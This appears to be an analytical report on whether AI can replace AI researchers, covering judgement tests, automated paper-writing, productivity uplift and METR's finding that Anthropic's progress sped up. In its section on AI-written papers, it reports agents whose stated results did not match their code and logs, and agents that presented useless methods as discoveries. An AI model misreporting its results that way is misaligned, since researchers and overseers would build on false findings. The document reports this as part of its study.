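Anthropic has tried to measure judgement within a project. It searched sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. In 129 of them, it found a moment where the researcher took a detour before getting back on track. Anthropic then showed various Claude models the work up to that moment and asked them to propose the next step. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the AI's next step or the researcher's was better.

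Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time. Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. With 129 cases, each figure has a margin of error of eight or nine percentage points, so AI has probably improved, though by an uncertain amount.

Anthropic chose moments where the researcher had gone wrong, which made the researcher's choices easier to beat. When it ran the same comparison on 127 moments where the researcher's choice was strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. If AI generally won 64% of the time where the researcher had gone wrong and 20% of the time elsewhere, it would beat the researcher on more than half of all decisions only if the researcher went wrong on over two-thirds of them. At a lab where researchers went wrong on one decision in five, AI would win about 29% of the time.

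The judge could also see where the researcher's choice led, but nobody carried out the AI's suggestion, which might have led to a worse detour. And a model could win most of the comparisons yet add less value than the researcher, if it chose slightly better on 60 small debugging decisions but much worse on the one that determined whether the project was worth finishing. A fairer test would pick moments at random, carry out both suggestions with the same compute and compare what each team had learned a week later.

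### Papers written by AI

Writing a complete paper requires both execution and judgement. Zhang and colleagues built ResearchArena, a simple system in which an agent receives a broad topic, thinks of an idea, runs experiments and writes the paper. They gave three agents 13 computer-science topics and three attempts at each, which produced 117 papers. An automated reviewer that read only the papers gave those from Claude Code an average of 5.45 out of 10, compared with 5.42 for a typical set of human submissions to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference.

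That apparent equality disappeared when reviewers could also see the code and logs. Claude Code's average score fell by 0.85, and the other two agents' scores also dropped. The reported results or settings didn't match the underlying files in 31% of Claude Code's papers, compared with 5% for OpenAI's Codex and 77% for Kimi Code. About half of the 117 papers relied on too few experiments, such as a single small dataset, and none was good enough for a top conference.

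The automated reviewer judged even human work poorly. Human reviewers had rated accepted ICLR papers 1.52 points higher than rejected ones, but the automated reviewer rated them only 0.25 points higher. *FARS* (2026), which describes another automated research system, reports similar leniency. In 282 reviews of 140 of that system's papers, experts were markedly stricter than an automated reviewer, although they found some of the papers strong.

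When Codex repeated its chip-intensive ResearchArena topics on more powerful hardware, its average score fell slightly, from 4.51 to 4.26. ResearchArena's agents ran on models from early 2026, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, so newer models might do better. But the later InnovationEval results suggest that misleading write-ups remain a problem.

### Why elite researchers are hard to test against

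None of these tests compares AI with a lab's best researchers, because those researchers' most valuable results are rare. Suppose one in ten of an elite researcher's projects leads to a major improvement, compared with one in twenty of an AI system's. A test would need more than 400 projects from each to have an 80% chance of detecting this twofold difference, and few researchers finish that many in a career.

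Feedback is also slow. A new design may look ordinary in small experiments and show a clear advantage only at much larger scale. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM, for example, grew with scale. A week-long test would reward whoever found a small gain fastest. It could even penalize good judgement, since a strong researcher might spend the week finding out that the obvious approach won't work at scale.

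Elite researchers also know things that nobody has written down, such as which failed ideas deserve another try and which results a colleague doubted. Some of the researchers Owen interviewed in 2024 thought AI's training data lacked many details of how to organize training across large clusters, though they weren't sure this was a major obstacle. A test run outside a lab may therefore underrate AI, because AI working inside the lab would have access to internal records and code. But the test could also overrate AI if it includes only problems that don't require such knowledge.

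Most tests use problems that someone has already solved. InnovationEval specified the area, the method to beat and the score, and its organizers knew that a better method existed and could be found with reasonable effort. A research director doesn't know whether a direction will lead to anything, and has to decide when to abandon it. An agent that always keeps looking would do well on a test where the answer exists, but could waste months of compute in a lab.

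### What the mathematics results add

Many of the open problems AI systems have solved in mathematics had no known answer. *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved!*, a November 2026 post by the researcher Sophie Huiberts, describes OpenAI's AI-generated disproof of a famous conjecture in optimization. Lean, a program that checks proofs, verified the disproof. Such results show that AI can do more than recombine what people already know how to do. They are stronger evidence of originality than any of the tests above, because the best human experts had tried and failed.

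Solving famous math problems is weaker evidence that an AI system can choose good AI experiments. People have already identified these problems as important, so the AI doesn't have to decide whether they are worth solving. Correct proofs are also easy to recognize. If an AI system submits 1,000 false proofs, the proof checker Lean will reject them all, but if it tests 1,000 useless training methods, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, about 50 will look like improvements. Telling these apart from real improvements takes more experiments, and the largest of these are expensive.

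Training probably widens this gap. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress has recently sped up mainly in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and labs can easily train models by trial and error. According to the same paper, progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check.

The ability to solve mathematical problems should transfer best to the parts of AI research that resemble mathematics, such as finding a faster way to run an existing model and verifying that its output hasn't changed. This ability should transfer less well to questions such as which data will make next year's largest model better at research, where a single trial may cost millions of dollars and give an ambiguous result.

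### From saturated tests to full substitution

When AI reaches the top score on one research test after another, it is tempting to conclude that it can replace researchers. That argument needs four premises:

1. AI matches or beats skilled people on tests of research work.
2. The tests cover everything essential that a lab's researchers do.
3. AI does as well on the lab's real work as on the tests.
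4. AI that can do every part of the research can run all of it without people.

AI matches skilled people on many well-specified tasks. On CORE-Bench, where AI has to reproduce published results from the original code and data, the success rate was about 20% in 2024, and the benchmark was saturated 15 months later. AI does not yet match skilled people at inventing training methods, designing evaluations or writing papers. On the tasks where it does, the human baseline is usually a skilled person with a few hours, not one of the best researchers in the field with a few months.

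It is more doubtful that the tests cover the essential work. In 2024, Owen showed eight AI researchers some tests, then in development, of writing and debugging research code. Six predicted that AI able to pass them would significantly automate AI R&D. The other two objected that research depends on harder, more open-ended tasks. Both views now look partly right, since AI does much of the coding at frontier labs while people still set the direction. Owen's interviewees thought that high-level planning took relatively little time but was crucial to a project's productivity, so tests could cover most of what researchers spend their time on and still miss this planning.

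The evidence on real work is also discouraging. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark-based horizons with the length of task that agents complete inside companies. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's own figures for October show that its agents finished fewer than half of two-to-four-hour tasks without help. But a task counts as unsuccessful in these figures even if the agent needed only a one-line reminder, and real requests are often vaguer than test instructions. Part of the gap may therefore be due to missing context, which a lab could supply, rather than a lack of ability.

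The last premise, that AI able to do every part of a lab's work can run the whole lab, fails if nobody catches its mistakes. The agents in InnovationEval presented useless methods as discoveries, and Astra mistook its own error for a finding. Human researchers can notice and correct such mistakes, but without them the next project would build on the false result. AI would have to become much better at checking its own or other agents' work before good scores on separate tasks meant that it could run a lab.

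These results don't show that full substitution is far off. Owen and Bye expect that models from a year earlier would have done far worse on their test, and in Anthropic's test of speeding up code, Claude went from slightly behind a skilled person to far ahead in under a year. The argument from saturated tests still fails, because those tests measure the wrong things and higher scores on them wouldn't fix that.

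### A better test

A lab could compare AI with its strongest researchers on long, open-ended projects. Each team would get the same general goal, such as reducing the compute needed to train a model of a given quality, and would choose its own problems. Owen's interviewees suggested a similar test, in which AI would improve a key measure in a large project and respond to setbacks. Projects should last at least six months, so that teams face the consequences of their early choices.

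Some teams would consist only of AI agents. The others would include the lab's best researchers, with full use of AI, because the removal test compares AI alone with people and AI together. Every team would have the same code, records of past experiments and total compute, including the compute its agents use for thinking. Since agents tend to do best on small budgets, the lab should repeat the comparison with budgets of several sizes. The Decoder describes METR's proposed "expenditure horizon", the budget at which AI and people achieve the same improvement for the same money. If that budget were far smaller than a real research project's, the lab would still need its researchers.

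Engineers outside the teams would then rebuild each proposed improvement and measure its compute multiplier at a larger scale than the teams had used. Fresh training runs would expose results that depended on luck. Judges should also assess the work without knowing who did it. Zhang and colleagues found that their agents had recognizable habits. Kimi Code tended to name its methods with acronyms, and Codex often phrased its titles as questions. Someone would therefore have to rewrite every report in the same style and remove such clues from the code.

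Twenty projects at $5 million each would cost $100 million. A frontier lab could afford that, but 20 projects are far too few to compare how often each side makes a rare breakthrough. The lab could get more data by asking both sides to predict the results of several hundred proposed experiments, then running a random sample, including some that both sides had rejected. This would measure how well each side recognizes a good idea. To measure which side can think of one that nobody else has proposed, the lab would have to keep the comparison going for years.

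## How much more researchers get done with AI

Comparing AI with a lab's best researchers would take years, but labs could get some evidence sooner from the people who already use AI all day. Published figures for labor uplift, the factor by which AI multiplies a staff's effective research labor, range from below 1 to about 12. Much of that spread arises because people measured different things at different times.

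### Speed, value and headcount

Labor uplift can mean three things:

- **Speed:** how much longer the same tasks would take without AI.
- **Value:** how much more useful work a person produces in a day with AI.
- **Headcount:** how many researchers without AI would be worth as much as one researcher with it.

Suppose a researcher with a 40-hour week spends 36 hours on her usual work, which AI doesn't speed up, and four hours getting an agent to build an interactive dashboard for her data. Building the dashboard by hand would have taken 120 hours, so she would never have done it. Her week's work would have taken 156 hours without AI, so her speed uplift is 3.9. If the dashboard is as useful to her project as five hours of ordinary work, her value uplift is only 41/40, or about 1.03.

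Speed uplift also depends on whether it is measured on the tasks people did before AI or the tasks they do with it. This researcher is no faster on her old tasks. METR (2026) shows that, if people divide their time sensibly, value uplift lies between speed uplift on the old tasks and speed uplift on the new ones. In one example, an engineer splits an eight-hour day evenly between documents, which take an hour each, and code changes, which take five. AI then cuts a code change to one hour, and the engineer still splits the day evenly. The old day's work now takes 4.8 hours, an uplift of 1.67. The new day's work would have taken 24 hours without AI, an uplift of 3. Under METR's assumptions about how documents and code combine, value rises 2.24-fold. METR uses the term "Cadillac tasks" for jobs that people do only because AI made them quick.

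Measuring uplift by headcount usually gives a larger number than measuring it by value, because ten people rarely get ten times as much done as one. If a lab with ten times the staff would do four times as much research, AI that makes everyone four times as productive has the same effect as a tenfold increase in staff. Cotra therefore describes a tenfold uplift as a time warp in which each researcher lives through ten days for every day outside, and warns against picturing it as a team of ten.

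The value measure comes closest to what labor uplift should mean, and it is also the hardest to observe.

### METR's trial of early 2025

The best-known experiment, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), measured how fast developers worked with and without AI. METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 tasks they wanted to do, and METR randomly decided for each one whether they could use AI. When they could, most used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

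Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had cut it by 20%.

The slowdown is out of date. It was measured with models that are now many generations old, and the developers knew their code so well that an assistant had little to add. Their mistaken belief that AI sped them up matters more today, because most current evidence on uplift comes from asking people. The developers thought they were working 1.25 times as fast as without AI but were working 0.84 times as fast, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. There is no reason to expect the same factor at a frontier lab in 2026, where people have far more practice with much better tools.

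### Why the follow-up failed

METR started a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. By February 2026, METR (2026) had concluded that the results were unreliable. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for the returning developers and 4% less for the new ones, but both confidence intervals included zero.

The main problem was that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part. Among those who took part, 30–50% said they held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI, and one finished none of the tasks on which METR had barred AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off more people.

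A trial can miss a large effect if developers hold back some of their tasks. For example, a developer might have nine tasks that take two hours each with or without AI, and a tenth that takes two hours with AI and 20 without. Across all ten, AI makes the developer 1.9 times as fast, but if the developer leaves out the tenth, the trial will show no uplift.

METR also couldn't trust the recorded times of developers who ran several agents at once. Someone who starts an agent on one task and works on another while waiting can't easily say how long either took. METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger than the one it measured, but it can't tell by how much.

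### What technical workers report

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders. It asked one question about how much AI sped up their work and three about how much it raised the value of that work. One of the value questions was how many copies of themselves, working without AI, their team would need to hire to replace them. The median reported uplift was 3x for speed and between 1.4x and 2x for value, depending on the question.

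On one of the value questions, the median respondent estimated an uplift of 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026, and predicted 2.5 for March 2027. People who used AI more, had more experience with it or worked at startups reported larger gains. METR's staff reported the smallest gains of any group. They may have corrected for the overconfidence METR had found, they may have overcorrected for it, or their work may suit AI less. METR leans weakly toward the first explanation.

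Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded to its survey, so those with strong views on AI may be overrepresented. METR also looked closely at seven respondents who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more value questions. It could see public results from two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

The gap between 3 for speed and at most 2 for value is consistent with people spending time on tasks like the dashboard. METR had expected a larger gap.

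### What Anthropic's staff report

Anthropic's staff report much larger gains. The median gain reported in the March 2026 poll of research staff was about fourfold, and Cotra wrote in November that employees were informally reporting gains of about 12-fold from internal models. She infers a similar gain, roughly tenfold, from the pace of Anthropic's progress, but calls that figure very uncertain.

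Better models could explain part of the increase from four to 12, but so could a growing number of Cadillac tasks. Anthropic gives an example of work that wouldn't otherwise have happened. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. If the fixes took up that engineer's whole month, the speed uplift was 48-fold. Yet Anthropic had never chosen to spend four years of an engineer's time on the fixes, so they were presumably worth less to the company than that time.

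The March poll tried to avoid this problem by asking about projects that people would have worked on regardless. But a project can include many optional tasks, and METR suspects that people answering Anthropic's surveys think about how long their current tasks would take without AI. Redwood Research, which guessed an uplift of about 1.55 at the time, believed that reasonably informed Anthropic employees would put it closer to 1.5 than to 4.

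People may also be thinking of the tasks where AI helps most. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 59% of Anthropic's staff say a task well suited to AI takes them a quarter of the time or less, compared with 26% of US adults who use AI at work. If such tasks used to fill half the week and nothing else got faster, doing them four times as fast would make the whole week's work only 1.6 times as fast.

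Another Anthropic survey probably erred in the opposite direction. The company asked 16 employees whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) criticizes the survey on several grounds besides its size:

- The lowest available answer was "<50% chance", so someone who thought the chance was 45% had to choose the same answer as someone who thought it was 1%.
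- The survey opened by telling staff that Anthropic would use it to help rule the capability in or out, and the table with the main question referred to capabilities "we don't expect to see".
- Five people initially gave higher answers. Anthropic followed up with them to clarify what they meant, which could have nudged them toward lower ones, though METR saw no sign of strong pressure.

METR recommends neutral wording, more respondents and an answer option for chances below 1%. For uplift surveys, it recommends asking explicitly about value, and asking managers or productivity researchers instead of having people assess their own output.

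### Working back from the amount of code

Records of output avoid some of the problems with surveys. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff merged about eight times as much code per person as in 2021–2024. Kwa estimates what this implies for research as a whole. If researchers used to spend a share β of their time coding, AI multiplies their code by M, and nothing else gets faster, then in the simplest case:

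labor uplift = M^β

With β at one half, eight times the code gives an uplift of √8, or 2.83. One might expect the result to depend heavily on σ, here the elasticity of substitution between code and other research work, but it hardly does:

| σ | Coding speedup needed to explain 8 times the code | Share of time now spent coding | Labor uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
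| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |

If code can't replace other work, researchers shift their time away from coding as AI speeds it up. They could then have produced eight times as much code only if AI had sped up coding enormously, which would free a lot of time for other work. If code can easily replace other work, researchers spend most of their time coding, and a much smaller speedup explains the same increase in code.

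The result is far more sensitive to the value of the code. In the early-2025 trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Nate Rush, a colleague of Kwa's, suggests that AI code may be 1.5 times as wordy and that about half of it may have very little value, which would leave about 2.5 times as much useful code. The formula then gives an uplift of 1.6. Kwa's central estimate of the uplift is 2.5, and he notes that any help AI gives with work other than coding would raise it.

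Anthropic can also compare each employee's output over time. Wilmers and colleagues found that the same employee's output rose as they adopted new AI tools. This can't be explained by the most productive people adopting the tools first, but people may adopt a tool when they have a project that suits it. The study measured output such as code, closed sales and processed contracts, which are easier to count than good research decisions.

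### Why uplift can't show replacement

Uplift measures what a lab would lose without AI. Even a perfect measurement of it would be little help in judging whether the lab still needs its people, because that depends on what the lab would lose without them.

Two labs with 1,000 researchers each could get the same tenfold uplift from AI in different ways. In the first, AI does the work of 9,000 researchers by itself, and the staff do the work of another 1,000. In the second, AI makes every researcher ten times as productive but can do nothing without direction. If all the researchers left, the first lab would keep 90% of its research labor and the second would keep none.

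If every lab were like the first lab, any uplift above 4 would pass the removal test, and a 12-fold uplift would mean that Anthropic could lose its entire research staff and keep 92% of its research labor. But in August, Anthropic found that none of its work was at AL5, where AI needs little or no human involvement, so its staff are clearly contributing more than the remaining 8%.

Output per person also stops being informative as a lab gets closer to full substitution. Suppose the first lab lets its researchers go while its AI stays the same:

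| Researchers left | Total work | Work per researcher |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 10 |
| 100 | 9,100 | 91 |
| 10 | 9,010 | 901 |
| 1 | 9,001 | 9,001 |
| 0 | 9,000 | Undefined |

If a lab cut its research staff to a thousandth of its former size and its total work fell by 10%, work per researcher would rise 900-fold. A lab that reported only work per researcher would therefore seem to be making great progress when it had just reduced its staff. Self-reports also become unreliable, because someone who spends the day approving agents' proposals would struggle to estimate how much they would have done alone.

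### Trials that would still work

METR is considering shorter, more intensive trials with higher pay, and trials where everyone gets the same fixed tasks. Both would reduce the amount of work that participants hold back from the trial. But fixed tasks measure only speed and leave out what people gain by changing which work they do.

A lab could instead randomize access to its newest model, giving it to some teams a month or two before the rest. Nobody would have to work without AI, so few people would object. Each trial would measure only the gain over the previous model, but a lab could repeat it with each release and multiply the gains. Three gains of 1.3-fold, for example, would multiply to about 2.2-fold. The estimates would be somewhat too low if the waiting teams also benefited from code and tools that the new model wrote for other teams.

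Taking AI away from whole teams would measure the full uplift, including the effects of meetings, code review and waiting for colleagues. It would also need fewer teams, because the effect is larger. If the output of similar teams varies by about 50%, a trial needs roughly ten teams in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a twofold uplift, and nearly 60 to detect a 1.3-fold one. The first few weeks should probably not count, since people would be out of practice at working without AI and many of their tools would be designed for use with agents.

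That would be an expensive experiment for a company racing its competitors. METR suggests a cheaper version, which is to ask people how much money they would want for giving up AI for a month, and then actually take it away from some of them. In its survey, where the question was hypothetical, the median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep access for a month. METR considers this weak evidence, partly because employers get most of the benefit of AI at work, and suggests asking employers the same question.

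To learn whether AI can replace researchers, a lab would have to limit human time instead of access to AI. It could give similar teams the same agents and computing power but different amounts of human time, such as 40, 20 and 4 hours a week per project. Human attention is already scarce at Anthropic, where Wilmers and colleagues found that even non-technical employees would need half the work week to read everything their agents write. If projects with four hours of human time did nearly as well as those with 40, most of the human time in the 40-hour projects would be adding little. The lab would still need some projects with no human time, because the last four hours could be when someone notices that the project is heading the wrong way.

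## How fast models are improving and how much of that is due to AI

If AI has made a lab's researchers much more productive, the lab's models should be improving faster. Checking this doesn't require anyone to estimate their own productivity or work without AI. In the most detailed attempt so far, published on November 5, 2026, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

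### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

From August 12 to October 29, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the METR staff interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyze the data.

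Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It said it wanted to protect confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and list important evidence it had to leave out, but outsiders have to rely on its judgement. Even the full evidence might not convince everyone, because METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's researchers were also very uncertain about it.

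*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that most, though not necessarily all, of the METR staff involved shared the central estimate. METR added that it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. If the figure is 1.3, Anthropic now makes as much progress in a year as it used to make in about 16 months, or in three years if the figure is 3.

### How a capability index works

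The public part of METR's case relies on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Both indexes combine many benchmarks into one score per model. They use item response theory, which test designers developed to compare people who had taken different exams. A common version, which Epoch AI uses for a related index of mathematical ability, predicts a model's chance of answering a question correctly:

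p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. If a is 0.1, a value chosen for illustration, and the difficulty is 150, a model with an ability of 140 would succeed 27% of the time. A model with an ability of 150 would succeed half the time, and one with an ability of 160 would succeed 73% of the time.

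A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the known scores. This works even when many scores are missing, because if a model was never run on the easy tests, its ability can be estimated from its scores on the hard ones. AECI uses about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal to Anthropic.

The method works less well for the best models, because few benchmarks are hard enough for them. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 120, the formula gives a success rate of 98.2% for a model with an ability of 160 and 99.3% for one with an ability of 170. A few mislabeled questions could hide that difference. Anthropic gave this as a reason for the large uncertainty in Claude Mythos Preview's score in April 2026. It considered the choice of benchmarks the largest source of uncertainty, because a different reasonable selection could favor or penalize the model's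 particular strengths.

### What a steeper slope means

Anthropic looks for acceleration using only the models that set a new high score for the company. It fits one straight line to the earlier models and another to the later ones, then divides the second slope by the first. METR's main estimate of this ratio is 1.9 for the period since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). dprkay (2026) estimates in *dprkay's Shortform* that the new trend is about 29 points a year, which implies that the old one was about 15. At the earlier rate, the past year's gains would have taken nearly two years.

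The ratio doesn't depend on the size of a point or on where the scale starts. But it is valid only if a point represents the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale. If points above 150 were half as hard to gain as points below it, a lab progressing at a constant rate would appear to double its pace when it passed 150.

The ratio also depends on where the second line starts. In April, Anthropic tried three starting points and got ratios from 1.86 to 4.3. When METR varied its own analysis, it got ratios from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. This range is a better guide to the uncertainty than the confidence interval, which assumes the main method is correct.

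When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. METR offers two possible reasons. Anthropic's earlier models may have been better than their scores indicated, in which case Anthropic has accelerated less than it appears. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case 1.9 may be closer to the truth for Anthropic. The published evidence doesn't show which explanation is right.

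### Why unreleased models matter

The data on public models alone could mean that Anthropic made one unusually good model and then went on improving at the old rate. Mythos Preview was almost six points above Anthropic's earlier trend, which put it about five months ahead. But Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released later, was only about one point above the trend.

METR could also use scores from models that Anthropic had not released. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026; RSI stands for recursive self-improvement) reports that these scores raise the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9 and make a single jump at Mythos an implausible explanation. A jump followed by faster growth is still possible. In dprkay's reanalysis, a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fit the data well.

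A jump in capability could come from one discovery or a larger model, and might not happen again. A steeper slope suggests that something keeps speeding up the work, as one would expect if AI were doing more of the research.

Unreleased models can also make acceleration look larger than it is. Suppose a lab normally finishes a model two months before releasing it. If analysts date old models by release and new ones by completion, they will attribute 14 months of progress to the most recent 12 months, and progress will look 17% faster than it was. A fair comparison has to date all models the same way.

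The index can also miss progress that matters for research. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report described an unreleased "Model 2" that scored only 1.5 points higher than Mythos 5 on AECI. Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Model 2 scored much higher than Mythos 5, 62.8% to 50.3%, on a test of how well it could substitute for Anthropic's researchers. A lab that built models mainly for its own research could improve them quickly at that work while its AECI trend hardly changed.

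### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

In April 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that its progress had sped up but attributed the gains it could identify to human research. By August, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company thought AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast.

The private version of the August report was less definite. According to Brinsa, its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

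Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at 2, so the difference between 1.97 and 2.03 matters for the policy, though it hardly matters for understanding the company's research and no available method could detect it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of July 15 were low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed the threshold already. This was nearly four months before Anthropic told investors that it might imminently meet the threshold.

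### From a doubled pace to the labor behind it

Cotra used METR's estimate to infer how much AI is helping Anthropic's researchers. She argues that if AI has roughly doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have multiplied the researchers' effective labor by much more than two.

Capabilities improve through better methods and through more training compute, and AI researchers mainly speed up the first. Suppose each normally provides half of a lab's progress, so that a pace of 1 consists of 0.5 from methods and 0.5 from compute. If compute grows no faster than before, a pace of 2 requires 1.5 from methods, or three times as much as before. More generally, if methods normally provide a share s of progress, an overall acceleration of A requires them to improve faster by this factor:

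m = 1 + (A − 1) / s

If two-thirds of progress comes from methods, m would be 2.5. Cotra thinks m is probably between 2.5 and 3, but uses 2 to 3 because the size and cause of the acceleration are uncertain.

Improving methods takes both research labor and experiment compute. If the two are equally important and the elasticity of substitution between them is 1, tripling the speed of improvement takes nine times the labor (3²). Cotra's speedup range of 2 to 3 therefore corresponds to a labor uplift of about 4 to 9.

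Faster progress also uses up the easier improvements sooner, so the uplift has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Suppose methods normally improve threefold a year but now improve three times as fast. After three months, they will be about 1.7 times as far along as they would otherwise have been. If the returns to research (r) are 1, the lab then needs 1.7 times as much research effort to keep up the new pace. Since labor accounts for half of that effort, the lab needs three times the labor it had when the speedup began, which is 27 times the labor it had before the speedup. If r is 3, it needs only 13 times its pre-speedup labor.

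In this way, Cotra estimates an uplift of roughly 10-fold, close to the 12-fold figure that Anthropic's staff informally report. This agreement only weakly supports either figure, because a modest change in her assumptions could have given 5-fold or 30-fold.

The elasticity of substitution, σ, makes an even larger difference. With equal weights on labor and experiment compute, and before allowing for ideas getting harder to find, the required uplift is:

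| Acceleration due to AI | Faster improvement in methods | Uplift at σ = 1 | Uplift at σ = 0.71 | Uplift at σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 3.9 | 9 |
| 1.7 | 2.4 | 5.8 | 9.5 | Impossible |
| 2 | 3 | 9 | 23 | Impossible |

At σ = 0.5, even unlimited labor could only double the pace at which methods improve, so AI labor could not have doubled overall progress. If AI labor did double Anthropic's pace under these assumptions, σ must be above about 0.61. σ could be lower if AI also reduced the compute each experiment needs, for example by speeding up the training code.

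In April, Anthropic estimated from private data that its staff's roughly fourfold uplift had less than doubled the pace of progress, and that doubling it would take an uplift about ten times as large, or about 40-fold, compared with Cotra's 10-fold. If progress rises as a fixed power of uplift, Anthropic's estimate implies that a fourfold uplift makes progress 1.3 times as fast and a 12-fold uplift only 1.6 times as fast. Either Anthropic underestimated in April how much uplift speeds up progress, its staff now get even more help than they think, or part of the recent acceleration has another cause.

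### Other causes of the speedup

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain. On a logarithmic scale, 80% of a doubling is a factor of about 1.7 (2^0.8), and Lifland and colleagues derive the same figure from METR's report. *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes that METR cited no decisive evidence of the cause. Anthropic redacted METR's reasons, so outsiders can only check how well other explanations fit.

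The most serious rival explanation for faster progress is a change in training methods. In 2024, labs began to use reinforcement learning on a large scale to train "reasoning models", which work through a problem step by step before answering. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score began to rise 90% faster in April 2024. AI agents were then too weak to have caused this, so the rate of progress can nearly double without AI doing much of the research.

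Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* fitted eight kinds of curve to early data on four measures of progress and tested how well each curve predicted later results. On ECI, METR's time horizons and a mathematics index, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models. The line for reasoning models was two to three times as steep. The fourth measure, based on a test where models get five attempts to write working code without outside tools, showed no acceleration. But it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed an acceleration.

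In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger argues that Anthropic may just have had the same speedup as OpenAI, but later. The 2024 acceleration came from OpenAI's models, while Anthropic's trend didn't change until late 2025, and each company's pace roughly doubled once. If coding agents had caused a new acceleration, one might expect OpenAI to have sped up again, since its researchers also rely on agents.

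This is a good explanation for the start of Anthropic's acceleration, and METR agrees that factors other than AI probably influenced it in late 2025. METR's 80% refers to the current acceleration. This explanation and METR's figure can both be right if a change in training gave Anthropic a temporary boost and AI assistance grew as that boost faded. But that timing would be a coincidence, and OpenAI's faster trend after 2024 didn't fade quickly. If Anthropic instead still has the full benefit of better training and AI has added a large boost, its pace should have more than doubled by now. The published scores are too few and too noisy to distinguish these possibilities.

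More compute is a less likely explanation. Lorica reports that METR is confident faster growth in training compute doesn't account for the acceleration. But experiment compute may also have increased, which could help researchers find better methods. With σ at 1, Anthropic would need a ninefold labor uplift to double its pace, or a 4.5-fold uplift if it had twice as much experiment compute as its earlier trend would have given it.

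Hiring alone couldn't have done it either. Under Cotra's assumptions, a lab with twice as many researchers as expected would improve its methods about 1.4 times as fast and its models about 1.2 times as fast. Doubling the pace of model improvement would take nine times the staff, even if the new staff were as good as the old and didn't get in each other's way.

Anthropic may also have become better at training for the kinds of tasks that benchmarks contain. Epoch AI found acceleration mainly on work that computers can check, and METR limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks. According to Naam, the length of the tasks that OpenAI's agents could complete in the company's real work grew much more slowly between June and October than benchmark-based forecasts implied. If Anthropic's progress was similarly uneven, it may have accelerated far less on the work its researchers find hardest than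 AECI suggests.

People may also give AI credit for human ideas. When Mythos Preview was new, some Anthropic staff claimed it had made major research contributions by itself. The company investigated and found the contributions were real, but smaller than they had seemed or different in kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. METR's interviews could contain similar mistakes about newer models. However, Anthropic investigated only claims that the model had made major contributions, so it may have missed contributions that nobody noticed.

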